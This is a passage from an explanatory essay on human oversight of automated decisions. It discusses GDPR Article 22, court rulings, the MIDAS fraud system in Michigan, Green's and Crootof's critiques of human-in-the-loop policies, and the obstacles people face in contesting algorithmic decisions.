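An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

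The word "solely" creates a loophole. A lender whose software rejects applicants automatically has to offer them these safeguards. If the lender pays someone to confirm each rejection, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated and that applicants therefore have no right to human review under Article 22. European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, but a rejected applicant can't see whether the reviewer read her file.

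In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A person who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA outlined how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give them one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

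This test depends on how the lender uses the score, not on who signs the decision, so it is harder for the lender to comply by having an employee approve decisions without reviewing them. Because the test concerns the score's influence, it can also apply when a loan officer thinks carefully and trusts the score for good reasons.

A score's influence on a decision is hard to prove. The German court that referred the case said that a low score led to refusal almost every time. This suggests influence, but an officer who never looked at the score might refuse most of the same people after reading their bank statements. Comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores would give better evidence. The faulty scores in Allegheny County happened to give De-Arteaga and her colleagues a comparison of this kind. Applicants have no access to such data, so a regulator would have to collect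 it.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision that someone approves with a click, without considering it, should therefore still count as solely automated. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement.

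The same Act lets organisations make solely automated decisions in more circumstances than before, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company may now have less reason to employ someone to click "approve", because it can automate openly and offer an appeal instead, but its customers then depend more on that appeal.

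### Adding a person to a faulty tool

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm, and the most demanding require meaningful human involvement.

Green argues that all of these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence contradicts. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial tool look safe enough to adopt, and when the tool goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

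A Michigan case described by Crootof and colleagues suggests that human review may reduce errors but still leave many. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

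The reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases, so comparing the two figures isn't a fair test of their effect. Even with a reviewer, the agency was wrong about nearly half the people it accused. A rule that required only human involvement would have allowed this to continue, even though the state had good reason to stop using the tool until it found out why it failed so often.

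Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, whereas now the people harmed by its decisions often have to show that something is wrong.

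An agency could gather some of this evidence by testing its own staff. Suppose it gives them 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it has established, along with the algorithm's recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. Staff correct 35 of the 50 errors and wrongly overturn 9 of the 450 right recommendations. They make 26 more right decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, which looks like a clear success.

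But if the algorithm is wrong in only 2% of real cases, staff who behave the same way will overturn about 20 right recommendations for every 14 errors they correct. The agency would have to adjust the test results for the real error rate, and the resulting estimate might still be too optimistic, because people probably read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

Such a test is also impossible where nobody knows the right answer, as with many bail decisions. Another objection to Green's proposal is that agencies have rarely had to prove that officials decide well without an algorithm. If only the new system has to meet a standard of proof, agencies may keep a worse old one. Green's requirement to justify the algorithm could address this if agencies had to compare the algorithm with current practice.

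Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The name comes from the lists engineers have used since the 1950s to divide tasks between people and machines. A policymaker notices that algorithms handle unusual circumstances badly and that people handle them well, so she adds a person. This ignores what happens when the two work together. The person may cancel the machine's speed advantage, and the machine may leave the person too little time to consider what is unusual about the case.

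Giving people more control can make a system more dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain distrusted its unreliable new navigation system and often used it in a manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

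A person who reviews an algorithm's output may also have reasons not to use her own judgment. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes NarxCare, one such algorithm, insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution, so she has a strong incentive to follow the score even if she thinks it is wrong.

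Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people, machine and organisation, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. US guidance for medical devices, for instance, covers whether people might have to use a device in a dim or noisy room or a moving vehicle. A comparable rule for a benefits office might cover how many files staff review and how much time they have for each. As far as Crootof and colleagues could tell, lawmakers had used almost none of the research on human error outside a few fields where machines can crash or kill people.

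### Reasons for a person other than accuracy

The professors also think that lawmakers should decide what they want the person to do. They identify nine roles, which can overlap.

| Role | Why the person is there |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
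| Dignitary | To treat the person affected with respect |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job |
| Interface | To connect the system with the people who use it |

They don't recommend all nine. A stand-in may be purely symbolic, and keeping doctors in work is a poor reason to involve them if more patients come to harm. But several of the roles offer a reply to Green. A person who never improves the accuracy of a decision might still explain it, take responsibility for it or hear an appeal, and a tenant facing eviction may reasonably want all three even if the algorithm is usually right.

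A person who only signs off on a decision cannot fill any of these roles. She can fairly answer for the decision only if she had the power, information and time to change it. Without them, she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She can justify the decision only if she knows the real reasons for it, or else she is making up a plausible explanation afterwards.

Dignity is harder to assess. Some scholars believe that letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats her as an object, and that involving a human is in itself a form of respect. A more modest view is that the human protects her dignity by doing something for her, such as listening to her account or letting her challenge the decision. This view seems more convincing, because an official who clicks "approve" without opening a tenant's file hardly seems to show her any respect, and she may wrongly believe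 that somebody considered her case.

People seem to care who decides. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts, then asked 223 people to consider how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person working with an AI was more capable and more benevolent than a fully automated system. Those who thought the decision-maker had more ability and integrity also rated the process as fairer.

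The link between human involvement and fairness was indirect, and Yurrita and colleagues note that two earlier studies found no significant difference between automated and mixed decision-makers. Crootof and colleagues cite another study in which decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved. Its participants cared far more about whether the organisation had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it.

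Participants in the holiday rental study judged a description, so they couldn't know whether the reviewer would read the file. They might have approved as readily of an official who signed off without checking as of a careful one. The result gives some support to the idea that people value human involvement, but it also supports Green's fear that promising a reviewer can win acceptance for a bad system.

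### What it takes to contest a decision

Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. The person affected has different needs. She has to know that a decision has been made about her, which many people in Michigan did not know until the state took their money. She also needs the reasons and records behind the decision, and enough time to find her own evidence. Someone with the authority to change the decision then has to consider that evidence, preferably before the decision takes effect.

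European law is strongest on the right to an explanation. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that such a customer must receive an understandable account of how the system used her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Article 86 of the AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in many decisions that seriously affect them.

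The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and they call the steps a person could then take to get a better result "recourse". Ji points out that recourse takes the existing rule for granted. Suppose a housing agency tells an applicant that she would have qualified without an eviction on her record. This is useful if she can wait for the record to expire. But if the eviction belongs to someone with the same name, or happened because a previous landlord broke the law, she needs to dispute the decision, and advice on how to score better next time doesn't help.

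Appealing a wrong decision may cost a person more than she can expect to gain. Suppose an agency wrongly claims that a woman owes $400, and she has a 60% chance of winning an appeal. Her expected gain is $240 (60% of $400), but appealing would cost her $300 in lost wages, travel and childcare, so she pays the $400 even though she doesn't owe it. The poorest people may be unable to appeal even when the odds are good, because they have to find the $300 first.

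Successful appeals can alert an agency to errors, but a low number of them is weak evidence of accuracy because people may not contest wrong decisions. If an agency wrongly decides 1,000 cases out of 50,000, and 100 of those people appeal and 80 win, it will have overturned 0.16% of its decisions. Managers may conclude that the system almost never fails, when it is wrong in 2% of cases and 920 people still have a wrong decision against them.

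Harvard's engineering school describes a study by Naveena Karusala, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues of what people do after a refusal. The study covered land ownership services in rural South India and affordable housing in the north-eastern United States. Neither service used algorithms yet, so the study shows how people deal with a bureaucracy that might adopt them.

People in both places could formally contest a refusal, but the process could be slow and complicated, especially for marginalised people. Social workers, lawyers and charities helped them understand their rights and options. The researchers compare this help to "accompaniment" in public health, where community workers guide patients through a health system. They recommend involving these helpers in the design of an algorithm, showing them how it reaches decisions and having the system put applicants in touch with them.

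A helper who reduced the cost of appealing to $100 would make it worthwhile to contest the $400 debt in the example. But the helper's time also costs money. If an agency saves on staff by sending confused applicants to a charity, it only moves the work from one group outside the agency to another. An agency that relies on such helpers should arguably pay for them.

Karusala and colleagues also question the emphasis on explaining refusals and would rather prevent mistaken ones. If a background check gives a borderline result for a housing applicant, they think the system should ask her for more information or pass the case to a person before anyone refuses her. This resembles learning to defer, except that the applicant can add facts that neither the model nor the reviewer has. It would not catch a mistake the model makes with high confidence, such as one based on an eviction record that belongs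 to someone else. To catch those mistakes, the agency could show applicants the records it intends to use and let them correct errors before it decides.
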